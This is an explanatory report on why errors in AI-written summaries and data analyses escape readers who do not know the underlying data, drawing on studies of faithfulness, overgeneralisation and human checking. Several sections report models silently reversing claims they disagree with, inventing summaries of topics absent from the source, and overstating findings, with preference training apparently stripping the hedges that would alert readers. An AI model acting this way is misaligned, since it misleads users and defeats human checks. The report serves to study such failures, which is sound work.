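# Why errors in AI-written summaries are hard to see for people who do not know the underlying data

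## What counts as an error in a summary, and what must a checker know to see it?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which word or piece of a word is likely to come next. People use such models to summarise material they have no time to read, such as interview transcripts, customer complaints, medical notes and company databases. At OpenAI, for instance, more than 3,500 employees use a data platform of 70,000 datasets, and *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes a tool that answers their questions about it in ordinary language. People who read such answers usually haven't seen the records behind them, so they have very little to help them notice an error.

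To summarise a document, the model receives the text and an instruction. It assigns a probability to each possible next word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the summary is complete. The probabilities depend on both the document and the patterns the model learned in training. This process does not check the finished sentences against the document, though a developer can add a check afterwards. To summarise a database, the model writes a query, a separate program runs it, and the model turns the result into prose. The program does the arithmetic reliably, but the model still chooses what to count.

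The source of a summary is the set of records, documents or tables that it summarizes. A summary is faithful if the source supports every statement in it. A contradiction is a statement that conflicts with the source. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a summary saying that the US drug regulator rejected the first Ebola vaccine, when the source article said the regulator approved it. An unsupported addition is a statement that nothing in the source backs up. An omission is something important in the source that the summary leaves out, and it can make even a faithful summary useless. Every summary leaves out most of its source, so someone has to judge what was important, and for whom.

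Many researchers call unfaithful statements hallucinations. According to *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), the word first meant text that was unfaithful to a source, later came to include factually false statements, and has no agreed definition. These are separate errors, and much confusion about AI summaries comes from treating them as the same.

### Faithful to the source, or true of the world

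*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) uses summaries of BBC news articles to distinguish unsupported claims from false ones. One article covered Zac Goldsmith's selection as the Conservative candidate for mayor of London. An early summarising system called him "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith", which was both unsupported and false. Another system dated the election to 2016, which was true but also unsupported, because the article never gave the year.

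Annotators then marked up 2,500 one-sentence summaries, five for each of 500 articles. More than 70% contained something that the article did not support, and over 90% of the information that the systems had added from outside the article was wrong. The journalists' own summaries were no more faithful (77% had unsupported material), because journalists add things they already know. A year later, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, found that much of the added content was true. These systems are obsolete and their error rates are a poor guide to current models, but the distinction between unsupported and false content still applies.

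A summary can also be faithful to source material that is wrong. Suppose fifty customers write in to say an app charged them twice, and all fifty are mistaken. A faithful summary reports fifty complaints about double charges. A summary that omits them without saying so may be closer to the truth about the app, but it is no use to a manager who wanted to know what customers are saying.

Language models do make this kind of silent correction. For *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of short documents in the style of an institutional report. The documents in each pair were identical except that one made a claim that models tend to agree with and the other made the opposite claim. Models summarised both, and a second language model, known as an LLM judge, graded the summaries. Every model that had gone through the usual safety training was less faithful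 to the opposite claim, by 4 to 32 percentage points. The worst was Claude Sonnet 4.6, since superseded, which reported only two thirds of those claims as written. On safety-related topics it refused the task nearly half the time, which a reader would notice. An open model, Tulu-3 70B, after one stage of its training, reversed the claim in 47% of the safety-related documents without any sign that it had done so.

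Researchers disagree about whether true statements that are not in the source should count as errors. Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept them where they improve the summary. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) point out in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* that human writers often add context on purpose. On science news, human summaries scored below the average of five recent models when the test penalised everything absent from the source, but their scores recovered once it allowed outside evidence. Accepting true additions seems right for newspaper readers, but counting all additions as errors is safer for people reading summaries of private records, because they cannot look up which additions are true.

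### A worked example: the billing complaints

In this invented example, a company's support staff log each complaint as a ticket with a date and a category. A manager asks an AI tool what changed in March and gets the sentence "Billing complaints rose 40%, from 300 in February to 420 in March." The percentage is right, since 120 is 40% of 300. To check the March figure, an engineer counts that month's billing rows in the ticket table and gets 420.

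In March, however, the support team re-imported 90 old tickets, and the import gave them new dates. The team also merged a category called "refunds" into billing, which added 30 tickets that would have been counted separately in February. Without those tickets, the March figure comparable to February's is 300 (420 − 90 − 30), so billing tickets did not rise.

The sentence summarizes the table faithfully but is false as a statement about customers. The engineer did not make a mistake either. Re-running the count repeats the false assumption that a March date means a March complaint.

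At another company, 120 more customers might really have complained in March. Its table could match the first company's in every column the count uses. The tool would then produce the same sentence, and the engineer would get the same 420, so nobody could tell the two companies apart from the sentence and the count alone. A suspicious engineer might find traces of the import, such as 90 tickets with oddly low serial numbers, but would first need a reason to look. Someone who runs the ticket system would already know about the import.

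People who build analytics tools describe the same pattern. *GROUND* (2026) warns that queries on company databases can run without errors and return a clean-looking number while violating the company's own definition of the thing counted. Venkat and Anjali (2026), who both work for an analytics vendor, give an example modelled on cases from practice in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* Someone asks how many sites in a state hold a certain chemical. A sensible query counts the rows whose location column names the state, and returns 2. The true answer is 213, because the organisation stopped filling in that column years ago and the state now appears only in the first characters of each site's identifier.

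### Source access, data knowledge and subject knowledge

A checker may have any combination of access to the source, data knowledge and subject knowledge. Data knowledge means knowing how people collected, coded and changed a dataset, and what its fields mean in practice. Subject knowledge means knowing the topic the records cover. More invented sentences from the billing report show which errors each of the three exposes.

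| Sentence in the report | What is wrong with it | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| "Billing complaints reached 520 in March." | The table gives 420. | Access to the source |
| "Customers blamed the new invoice layout." | No ticket mentions the layout. | Access to the source, and time to read the tickets |
| "Billing complaints rose 40%." | The import and the merged category account for the whole rise. | Data knowledge |
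| "There were 60 chargebacks, meaning refunds that the company chose to give." | A chargeback is a reversal through the customer's bank. | Subject knowledge |

Access to the underlying data is often difficult in practice. A checker may be able to open a folder of several thousand transcripts but still will not read them. *Steering Semantic Data Processing With DocWrangler* (2025) calls this distance between users and their own documents the "gulf of comprehension". The paper presents a tool for building pipelines, which are chains of steps, some run by a language model, that turn many records into one report.

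Data knowledge is mostly specific to a company. In *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents* (2026), it includes how the company defines a metric, which of several tables is authoritative, and which time window is right. A checker can be good with databases and still not know these things.

People who know the subject can often tell that a summary looks wrong, but usually not what it should say. A billing manager who knows that prices and invoices did not change in March would find a 40% rise odd and start asking questions. But if the company had raised its prices that month, the same manager would have found the 40% rise believable and missed the error. To say what a correct summary would contain, a domain expert needs to know both the subject and its records. An experienced doctor in the first week at a new hospital knows medicine but does not yet know the hospital's records.

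*Era by Eon* (Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the software company Eon, shows that AI agents can be much better at computing over data than at knowing which data to trust. The benchmark generates a fictional company and asks agents, which are language models with access to the company's systems, questions about it. When the questions or the company's documents state every rule and the agents can run code, the four strongest models answer 22 to 25 of 27 questions correctly. In eight further questions, the obvious record is misleading. For example, a contract record gives a customer's service credit as 0%, but a salesperson promised on a recorded call a credit that works out at 15%. The best agent, which used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, got 18 of 24 attempts right on these eight questions, and four of the six models got at most 6. Two questions required picking the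 valid record from several similar ones, and twelve agents with three tries at each gave one correct answer in 72 attempts. The strongest agents searched less on those two questions than on any of the others and never declined to answer, which fits Gruenbaum and colleagues' reading that an agent finds a plausible value and stops.

The benchmark is easier than the billing case in one respect, because its designers made sure that the evidence for each hidden fact is somewhere in the systems the agents can search.

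### Where people keep the caveats

A tool can sometimes find evidence of a fault in the data, but only if somebody has written the fault down. Xu and colleagues show their tool explaining an apparent December dip in the use of one ChatGPT feature. A logging fault had begun on 13 November 2025, so the data undercounted usage. They present this as a benefit of letting the tool search the company's messages and documents.

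For *Here's what you need to know about my data*, Lin, Lisnic and colleagues interviewed 14 domain experts and analysts in fields including psychiatry, weather forecasting and eviction policy. They asked each for a case where the data "did not look right", and all 14 described one. The researchers use "data caveats" for known issues with a dataset, and "data hunches" for an analyst's more specific ideas about how the data departs from reality.

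One human services analyst described staff who told their supervisors that they were overworked. The supervisors saw no change in the recorded hours from previous months, because the staff had been too busy to enter them. This is the reverse of the billing example, since the workload rose while the recorded hours stayed flat. A consultant had estimated the value of forestry in a region over a certain period, until a historian of the area pointed out that a fire had burned there for several years, so there had been no forestry to value. Neither the data nor the documentation mentioned the fire. Two suicide researchers worked with diagnosis codes that clinicians enter for billing, sometimes so that a patient can get a certain class of drug.

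Most of the 14 people did not document their analysis. The only records were in e-mails and chat histories, some of which expire. The only data analyst in one government office relied on memory for the caveats. She told an intern which data to ignore but was unsure whether she had covered everything, and she had probably re-analysed data that she had forgotten discarding. The people who did keep proper notes mostly had someone scrutinising their work, such as a journal's readers or an outside technical reviewer.

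Some participants left caveats out on purpose. A housing strategist thought that saying too much about them in a memo for the mayor would be "a distraction". Leaving them out is reasonable when the mayor can call the analyst, but it works less well when the memo later becomes the source for a language model, which has only the text.

The study was not about AI, and it cannot show how common undocumented caveats are, because the participants came from the researchers' own professional networks and all but one lived nearby. But it found such caveats in very different lines of work, among people who knew their data well and admitted that they kept poor records.

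### Why approval does not measure accuracy

An easy way for a team to test a summarising tool is to have engineers or users read some outputs and mark each one good or bad. If they do this without opening the source, they are making a plausibility check, which means they judge only whether the summary reads as reasonable. The two companies' reports in the billing example would get the same mark, although one is true and the other false. These marks measure how convincing the text is, so a tool whose errors all read well would get full marks.

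Experiments suggest that a text can convince raters despite its errors, even when they have the source. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had one group of paid online workers score the overall quality of model outputs, including summaries of news articles, and another group mark specific errors. Refusing to answer lowered the overall score most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the input lowered it much less. The researchers then instructed the models to write either assertively or cautiously. Compared with the researchers' own careful annotations, the workers missed factual errors and misrepresentations, and they missed more of them in the assertive text. Developers train models on ratings like these, and the study offers preliminary evidence that such training makes outputs more assertive.

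Scoring a summary's qualities separately can show differences that a single score would hide. Liu and colleagues had readers score summaries by humans and by five recent models. The human summaries scored higher on faithfulness and informativeness, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher on coherence. Those readers still ranked the human summaries higher overall, so readers do not always prefer the more fluent summary.

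Users' satisfaction is no better a guide. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave 162 people an accurate, flattering or unflattering description of a model, then had them work with it. How their opinion of the model changed with use depended on whether it met their expectations and how confident they felt. The quality of the work they produced with it did not predict the change. The tasks were things like drafting a message to apply for a sales job, not summarising, and these users could see what they had made, which is more than a manager can see when reading a summary of March complaints.

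Spot-checking, which means comparing a sample of summaries with their sources, is an improvement and would expose the wrong total and the invented complaint about invoices. Which errors it exposes still depends on the checker. A checker's catch rate is the share of real errors that the checker notices. The engineer's catch rate might be close to 100% for miscounts, but it is zero for errors involving re-imported tickets until someone from the support team mentions the import.

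## Which errors look like correct text?

A reader can spot some mistakes in a summary without the source, such as parts that do not add up to the total or a customer's name that changes from Davies to Davis between paragraphs. Other mistakes leave well-formed, believable sentences, and a reader can find them only by opening the source or by already knowing roughly what a correct summary would contain.

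### Omissions

Suppose a customer tells an interviewer, "I like the app and use it every day. I'm cancelling in June because it no longer connects to my bank." A model summarises this as "The customer likes the app and uses it daily." The interview supports every word, but the company won't learn that it is losing a customer, or why. Nothing in the summary shows that anything is missing. A renewals manager who has read enough of these interviews to wonder whether the customer plans to stay might notice the omission.

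Omissions can also grow without the rest of the summary getting worse. In *From Single to Multi*, Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024) gave five models sets of two to ten news articles or conversations and asked for the main points on one subtopic. The documents were artificial and built around a known list of points, so the researchers could count both the points a model missed and the points it should not have included. As the sets grew, the models missed more points, but for most models the share of points that should not have been included changed by no more than about five percentage points. Someone who checked only the sentences in the summaries would have seen little difference.

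### Findings stated too broadly

The abstract of one clinical trial concluded that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, wrote that dulaglutide "is an effective and safe treatment option" for these patients. This sentence would look normal in a medical textbook, but it omits the dose, the placebo and the 26 weeks, and it adds a claim of safety that was not in the abstract's conclusion.

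Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the scientific abstracts and articles they came from. They called a conclusion "generalised" if it had any of three features:

- It describes a whole category with no "many" or "75%" to limit it, as in "parental warmth is protective".
- It uses the present tense, where the past tense would tie the result to the people studied.
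- It recommends an action instead of describing a result.

Across all the abstracts, the odds of a generalised conclusion were twice as high in the models' summaries as in the originals. The differences between models are clearest in the medical abstracts, where only 20 of the 100 originals had a generalised conclusion.

| Model | Summaries with a generalised conclusion, plain request | The same, when the request stressed accuracy |
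|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

The increase over the originals was statistically significant for six of the ten models. It was not significant for any of the three Claude models, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 40% was double the originals' 20%.

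The right-hand column shows that telling the models to avoid inaccuracies made generalised conclusions more common in every model that got this instruction except Claude. Zahraei and colleagues saw something similar when they told models to reason step by step before summarising. Llama 3.1 70B's share of faithful summaries fell from 70% to 54% for documents whose claims the model tends to disagree with. A user who adds "be accurate" to a request will probably trust the summary more, but this evidence suggests they may have less reason to. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, did help. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of zero than at 0.7, but people who use the ordinary chat websites usually can't change this setting.

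These percentages overstate the danger because the three features are grammatical. In one pair that Peters and Chin-Yee print, about weight-loss surgery and cancer, little changes except that "was associated" becomes "is associated", yet this counts the same as calling a drug safe. They did not judge whether the evidence justified the broader claims, and they accept that it sometimes does. Still, someone who asks for a summary wants to know what the researchers concluded, and can't tell from the summary that the tense has changed.

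All ten models are now out of date, but newer ones may have the same tendency. *Generics in science communication* (2026) reports that models including DeepSeek-V3.1 rated broad scientific statements higher than both laypeople and experts did.

### Correct figures with the wrong meaning

A company invites 1,200 customers to take a survey. Of the 200 who reply, 120 say they would buy again. A summary reports that "60% of customers would buy again". Those 120 customers are 60% of the people who replied and 10% of the people invited, and nobody knows the figure for customers in general.

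A summary can get the period or the unit wrong in the same way. If a log lists 240 outages from January to June, "240 outages last quarter" doubles the rate. Suppose a support team records waits in business hours, in a column headed "wait", and the average is 45. "Customers waited 45 hours on average" sounds like about two days, but they waited more than a working week.

All of these figures would pass a quick check. Anyone who searches the source for 240 or 45 will find it, and 120 divided by 200 is 60%. The error is in the words around the number, and finding it requires knowing who answered the survey, what the log covers and how the team counts hours. Liu and colleagues list shifted quantities, reversed causes and reordered events among the distortions that checking methods still do not reliably detect.

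### Abbreviations and typical details

A cardiologist writes "Known MS, on warfarin," meaning mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve. The AI summary reads "The patient has multiple sclerosis and takes warfarin." Doctors use "MS" for both conditions, so the model had to choose one, and a reader who sees only the summary can't tell that the original was ambiguous. Someone who knows that warfarin is a blood thinner, more likely to be prescribed for a heart problem, might doubt the summary, but even doctors miss wrongly expanded abbreviations.

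In other cases the model adds something that the source never mentioned. For example, a note might read "Came in with chest pain. Tests done, sent home," and the summary "The patient came in with chest pain and went home after a normal ECG." An ECG, which records the heart's electrical activity, is a routine test for chest pain, and a patient who is sent home has probably had a normal one. Notes like this usually mention it, so the model is likely to add it and a medical reader is unlikely to question it. The addition may well be true, but if nobody did an ECG, the next doctor may rely on the summary and skip the test.

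Belem and colleagues remark that invented content is hard to identify because it often amounts to a slight change in wording.

Instructions do not reliably prevent such additions. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise 200 clinical trials for doctors, patients and insurers. The prompts told them to use only the trial record and to acknowledge missing data. One annotator then scored 51 of the summaries on six aspects of faithfulness, from 1 for a clear violation to 3 for full faithfulness. The summaries scored lowest on avoiding unsupported claims, with an average of 1.55, and next lowest on the accuracy of their numbers, with 2.29. These scores are rough because one person scored a small sample, but they are low for models explicitly told not to add anything.

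### Summaries of things nobody said

Suppose a company asks a model what forty interviewees said about delivery times, and none of them mentioned delivery. The model writes: "Views on delivery were mixed. Some participants praised its speed, while others reported delays." That summary would fit almost any company that delivers things, so readers who don't know what the interviewees said would not find it odd.

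Belem and colleagues tested for this in 2024. For 250 of their document sets, they asked models about a related subtopic that none of the documents discussed, and told them to answer "No insights found" in such cases. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote a summary anyway up to 79% of the time, and GPT-4o up to 44%. Llama 3.1 70B did best, correctly declining in about 71% of cases. In general, the models declined less often as the number of documents rose, which is a problem because people turn to these tools when they have too many documents to read.

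Those figures come from models that are now obsolete, and the evidence on newer models is less direct. Williams's prompts included an instruction to acknowledge missing data, but unsupported claims were still the main failure. The strongest agents in the Eon benchmark never declined the two questions that almost every agent got wrong. Neither test included a question about a topic that was completely absent, so neither gives a rate comparable to the 79% and 44%. Users can get a rough idea of how a summarising tool behaves in a few minutes by asking it about several things that are certainly not in the source.

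### What a reader's approval is worth

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how little a plausibility check can reveal about errors like these. In an invented example, 100 out of 1,000 summaries are wrong. A reader who does not know the source accepts 882 of the 900 correct summaries (98%) and 90 of the 100 wrong ones (90%). Of the 972 accepted summaries, 90 are wrong, so the check lowers the error rate only from 10% to 9.3%.

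An informed reader passes the same 98% of the 900 correct summaries but only 30% of the 100 wrong ones. Of the 912 summaries that pass, 30 are wrong, or 3.3%.

The general formula is:

share of passed summaries that are wrong = (w × m) ÷ (w × m + (1 − w) × r)

Here *w* is the share of summaries that are wrong, *m* is the share of wrong summaries that the reader approves, and *r* is the share of right ones that the reader approves. The further *m* is below *r*, the more informative the reader's approval is. If they are equal, approval carries no information about whether a summary is right. For the uninformed reader, *m* is 90% and *r* is 98%, so they are nearly equal.

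The uninformed reader approves 97% of the summaries and the informed reader 91%. A team that saw only these approval rates could not tell which reader was informed, and might conclude that the tool had done better with the uninformed one.

The uninformed reader's rejections are more informative than their acceptances. Of the 28 summaries they reject, 10 (36%) are wrong, compared with 10% of the whole batch. A team should therefore follow up complaints from people who don't know the data, even though a lack of complaints from them is little evidence that the summaries are correct.

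### Why the surviving errors read well

The mix of errors also changes as a tool improves, because people fix the errors they can see. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an early version makes 100 errors in a test, 60 obvious and 40 that read well. Testers notice 90% of the obvious errors and 5% of the others, and developers fix every error the testers notice. That removes 54 obvious errors and 2 that read well. Of the 44 that remain, 38 read well (86%, up from 40% at the start).

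The new version of the tool has fewer than half as many errors as the first, but the testers will catch a much smaller share of them. They caught 56 of the 100 errors in the first version. With the same skill, they will catch about 17% of the 44 in the new one, because they have already removed most of the errors they can see. A team that measures its reviewers' catch rate on an early version and still quotes it a year later will overestimate how well they do.

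Training may have a similar effect before a tool is released. The raters whose scores shape a model can only mark down errors they notice. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that raters may also prefer confident, widely applicable answers to hedged, precise ones, which would reward overgeneralising, but they did not test this.

Zahraei and colleagues came closer to observing the process. They also tested Tulu-3 70B before direct preference optimisation, a training stage in which the model learns from pairs of answers with one marked as better. Before this stage, the model silently reversed 6% of the safety-related claims it tended to disagree with and reported 91% faithfully. Afterwards, it reversed 47% and reported 36% faithfully. Hedging, such as turning "confirmed" into "alleged", only rose from 2% to 5%. Zahraei and colleagues conclude that this stage trains away the hedges and disclaimers that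 would have alerted a reader. The hedging figures don't quite support that, since hedging was rare to begin with and rose slightly, but most of the new errors were silent reversals, which readers can't see.

Other models fail more visibly. On the same kind of document, Claude Sonnet 4.6 silently reversed the claim in only 1.3% of cases, and Gemma-3 27B, an open model from Google, often reported the claim faithfully and added a separate disclaimer. Two tools with the same overall error rate can therefore differ greatly in how safe they are to rely on.

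### How often recent models make mistakes

Published error rates for models of 2025 and 2026 run from under 2% to over 20%, mainly because they measure different things.

The software company Vectara runs a public leaderboard of how often models' summaries contain unsupported claims. It rebuilt the leaderboard in November 2025 because the best models' scores on the old one had become too close together. Each model summarises more than 7,700 articles on subjects such as law, medicine and finance, some of them very long, and is told to use only the text provided. An automatic detector flags summaries that the article does not support. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, had 3.3% of its summaries flagged. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-4 were all above 10%, and the newly released Gemini 3 Pro was at 13.6%. Those four were among the most capable models available, so general ability is a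 poor guide to faithfulness. Rates were higher for longer and more technical articles.

Vectara sells tools for detecting and correcting such errors, and its detector makes mistakes. The score also does not count omissions, so a model could do well by writing short, cautious summaries that leave out what the reader needed.

A second leaderboard, FaithJudge, uses an LLM judge and different material. The rates in the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) range from 6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 21% for Qwen2.5 72B. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B have almost the same rate, at 16.1% and 16.4%. Yet on Peters and Chin-Yee's medical abstracts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had generalised conclusions in 40% of its summaries and Llama 3.3 70B in 89%. A buyer who compared the two models only on FaithJudge would not learn that Llama 3.3 70B overstated findings far more often.

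Williams cites a study by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians checked 12,999 sentences of AI-written clinical summaries and judged 1.47% of them to be hallucinated. They classed 44% of these as major errors, meaning ones that could affect a diagnosis or treatment. The 1.47% rate is lower than Vectara's, but it is per sentence. If errors fall independently, about a quarter of 20-sentence summaries would contain at least one. Errors probably cluster in difficult cases, which would lower that share.

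Belem and colleagues' paper is often a source of alarming numbers because, according to its abstract, up to 75% of the content in the summaries was hallucinated. That figure needs care because it counts every point that failed to match the researchers' list, including points that were merely vague or off topic. When the researchers checked more than 700 points by hand, outright invention accounted for at most 9% of any model's errors on news articles. Subtly misrepresented details, which are harder for a reader to notice than vagueness, made up 9% to 36%.

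### How human writers compare

Human summaries contain errors too, and for a few years several studies found that models made fewer. In one of these studies, cited by Liu and colleagues, Pu and colleagues (2023) found that people preferred the models' summaries, and concluded that conventional summarisation research was no longer necessary.

Liu and colleagues found the reverse in June 2026. Besides asking readers for scores, they ran four automatic fact-checking methods, which split each summary into single claims and look for evidence outside the source. Human summaries scored higher than those of the five recent models, by average margins of 0.04 to 0.13 out of 1. The models' summaries had simpler sentences and a less varied vocabulary, and they followed the source's order more closely. Liu and colleagues think this simplicity is part of why readers find the models' summaries so fluent.

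They blame the earlier results partly on the use of a single overall preference score, which rewards fluency, and partly on tests that count anything from outside the source as a hallucination. The second explanation is only partial, because such a test put the models ahead on only one of their five datasets, the science news.

The quality of the human summaries probably matters more. Most of the BBC journalists' summaries that Maynez and colleagues examined contained unsupported material, so they are easy to improve on. When Liu and colleagues repeated their comparison with newly written human summaries, the human lead in faithfulness and informativeness grew on every dataset. Peters and Chin-Yee also set a high standard by using expert-written summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest of medical research. Those summaries were not significantly more likely than the original articles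 to contain generalised conclusions. The odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high in summaries of the same articles by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries.

Few companies have writers like that to summarize their support tickets, and the alternative to a model's summary is often a rushed one by a junior colleague, or none. Liu and colleagues' datasets cover fiction, news, science, academic talks and EU law, but not clinical notes or customer conversations, so their result does not show who would summarize those better.

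## Do people who do not know the data catch the mistakes in AI-written analyses?

People who do not know a dataset catch some mistakes in AI-written analyses of it, but not reliably. In several experiments, they missed errors that they could have found in the material they were given. No experiment seems to have tested errors like the re-imported support tickets, which readers cannot detect from the report alone.

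### Marketing staff checking sales analyses

For *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) recruited ten people who worked in marketing, sales or business development. All used marketing data at work at least once a month, and none had professional experience in programming or data science. The researchers gave Meta's Llama 3.1 70B eight tasks on 27 weeks of marketing and sales data from a hypothetical TV company. For each task, the model wrote and ran code, then explained its methods and results in plain English. Virk and Liu corrected any explanation that did not match the code. Participants saw only the explanations, so they were looking for flaws in the approach rather than programming errors.

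The study encouraged participants to be suspicious of the AI's work. A highlighted note on every task warned that the AI often makes mistakes and that some are hard to notice. Participants had to restate the method in their own words and then list its shortcomings. The three best performers earned a $6 bonus on top of their $8 pay.

Even so, the group caught no flaw consistently. All ten people missed some of the flaws that Virk and Liu call safety-critical, meaning that they could lead to a bad decision if nobody noticed them. Four of the tasks give an idea of what people saw and missed:

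| Task | Flaw in the model's answer | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Add new variables that help predict sales | It left out useful ones, such as the delayed effect of marketing | Nobody |
| Adjust prices, advertising and so on to maximise sales | It never considered going beyond past levels | Nobody |
| Find the gain from the best price between $800 and $1,200 | It tested only $1,000 | 5 of 10 |
| Explain sudden peaks in sales | It ignored holidays | A minority |

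The holidays are the most telling case, because salespeople know that holidays affect sales. Virk and Liu conclude that participants had trouble applying what they knew in an unfamiliar technical setting. Participants also noticed explicit mistakes more often than missing elements, which fits the earlier point that nothing in the text shows an omission.

Another answer compared two ways of predicting sales and recommended the one with a mean squared error (the average squared gap between predicted and actual sales) of about 133,936,095. The square root, about 11,600, gives a rough idea of how far off a typical prediction was. That could be excellent or useless depending on how much the company sells, which the explanation did not mention. A marketing associate saw no "obvious deficiencies" in the method. A chief marketing officer made a good objection without using statistics, complaining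 that "we're just supposed to trust the results".

Some features of the study make the participants look worse than they were. The list of flaws included every valid one that any participant raised, so it was bound to contain many that only one person had noticed. Some of the flaws are also debatable. The task about maximising sales asked for "reasonable ranges", and staying within past spending levels was arguably sensible because the 27 weeks of data hold no evidence about higher spending. The study also had only ten participants. If one in four marketing staff would notice a given flaw, everyone in a group of ten would still miss it about 6% of the time.

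The study also can't show whether participants could tell a good analysis from a bad one, because every answer had at least one flaw and so there was no sound analysis for them to reject by mistake. At least one participant did object to something that was fine. A real estate manager wanted to test the prediction on more data than was used to train the model, but the usual practice is to train on more data than is used for testing.

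### Numbered steps and alternatives

Virk and Liu suspected that the model's decisions were hard to spot in a paragraph of text, and that readers struggled to imagine what else the model could have done. They recruited 18 more people and had the model answer the eight tasks again, this time in numbered steps. In half of the answers each person saw, the steps also came with two alternatives the model could have chosen.

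With numbered steps alone, 8 of 9 people noticed that the model had tested only one price, compared with 5 of 10 in the first survey. When the alternatives were included too, only 4 of 9 noticed. These groups are too small to show that one layout works better than another. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, gives p = 0.14 for the first comparison and p = 0.13 for 8 of 9 against 4 of 9, so chance could explain either difference. Of the dozens of flaws on the list, this was the only one for which numbered steps made a substantial difference.

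On four tasks, the people who saw the alternatives found the most flaws by a large margin, although those flaws had little to do with the alternatives. On three other tasks, they found fewer than people who saw only the steps. Virk and Liu think the alternatives may have prompted people to think harder in some cases and overwhelmed them with technical detail in others. Some participants recognised the better alternatives and some did not, and neither professional experience nor time spent explained the difference.

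The participants knew marketing, but they did not know this dataset, programming or statistics, so the results do not prove that people need to know the data to catch the mistakes. Because the company was hypothetical, there was also no group that knew its data from the inside to compare them with. Virk and Liu say that people might catch more errors in their usual work.

### Analysts who could read the code

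Two earlier studies tested people who had the technical skills that the marketing staff lacked. In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023) watched 22 employees of a large software company check answers from Code Interpreter, an early data analysis tool in ChatGPT. All had experience with data analysis, and most could program at least a little. They could see the AI's explanation, its code, the original data and the intermediate tables.

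The analysts switched between following the procedure, to see what the AI had done, and looking at the data, to see whether it made sense. They followed the procedure at some point in 44 of the 52 checks but focused on the data in only 25, and in 17 of those 25 they turned to the data after something had already looked wrong. This is a weakness when a sound procedure is applied to faulty data, because a checker who sees a sensible procedure has no reason to look further.

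General knowledge sometimes gave analysts a reason to doubt an answer. One noticed that *Jurassic World* is not a Bollywood film, and another thought that 2,800 flights sounded like a lot for one day. These plausibility checks worked because the answers were odd enough to surprise someone who did not know the data.

Gu and colleagues list the steps of every check, so we can count how often the analysts became suspicious. The analyst noticed a possible problem in 28 of the 39 checks where the AI's answer was wrong (72%) and in 6 of the 13 where it was right (46%). These were only initial suspicions, and some may have been about the wrong thing. But the gap is small enough that an analyst's suspicion was only modest evidence of an error.

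One analyst made the same mistake as the engineer who re-counted the billing tickets. The question was how many different products customers had returned, but the AI had counted the units returned. The analyst read the AI's explanation and code, worked out what the data should show if both were right, found that the data matched, and accepted the answer.

People may catch more mistakes when they can see both the AI's assumptions and a description of the data. In another task, the AI assumed that a column called "2021" in a hotel dataset gave each hotel's rank that year, when it was only a marker. The AI had listed this assumption, and Gu and colleagues had given the analysts a description of every column. Five of the six analysts who checked this answer noticed a possible problem. Six people is a small sample, but the result makes sense because they could compare the assumption with the description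 that contradicted it. Company data often comes without such descriptions, as the interviews about undocumented caveats showed.

In *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (2024), Kazemitabaar, Williams and colleagues tested 18 people who regularly analysed data in Python. They chose six tasks that the AI had failed in every trial run, explained the data to the participants, and told them they were responsible for finding and fixing the mistakes. Each participant attempted all six tasks. In 31 of the 108 attempts (29%), the participant said the task was done when errors remained.

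The study mainly tested whether breaking the AI's work into parts would help people check it. It compared an ordinary chat with two new tools, one that showed the AI's assumptions, plan and code as three separate phases and one that worked through the task one small step at a time. People could edit the assumptions in both new tools, and they rated checking as significantly easier with either of them than with the chat. But they needed 13 hints about remaining errors with the chat, 10 with the phases and 8 with the steps, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.61). With only 18 participants, the study may have missed a real benefit. It does show that a team shouldn't use people's ratings of how easy checking is as a measure of how many errors they catch.

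So people who can program and have had a short introduction to the data still do not reliably catch errors, at least within the 15 minutes Kazemitabaar and colleagues allowed for each task.

### When a better layout helps

Layout can clearly affect how many mistakes people catch when everything needed for the check is on the page. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, asked 125 people to judge worked solutions to school maths problems, most of which contained a planted mistake. People who read the solutions as ordinary text detected 73.5% of errors. Three interactive layouts raised this to between 80.6% and 85.6%. A diagram that linked each number to the step that used it had the highest detection rate and was also the fastest, at 58 seconds a problem compared with 65 for text.

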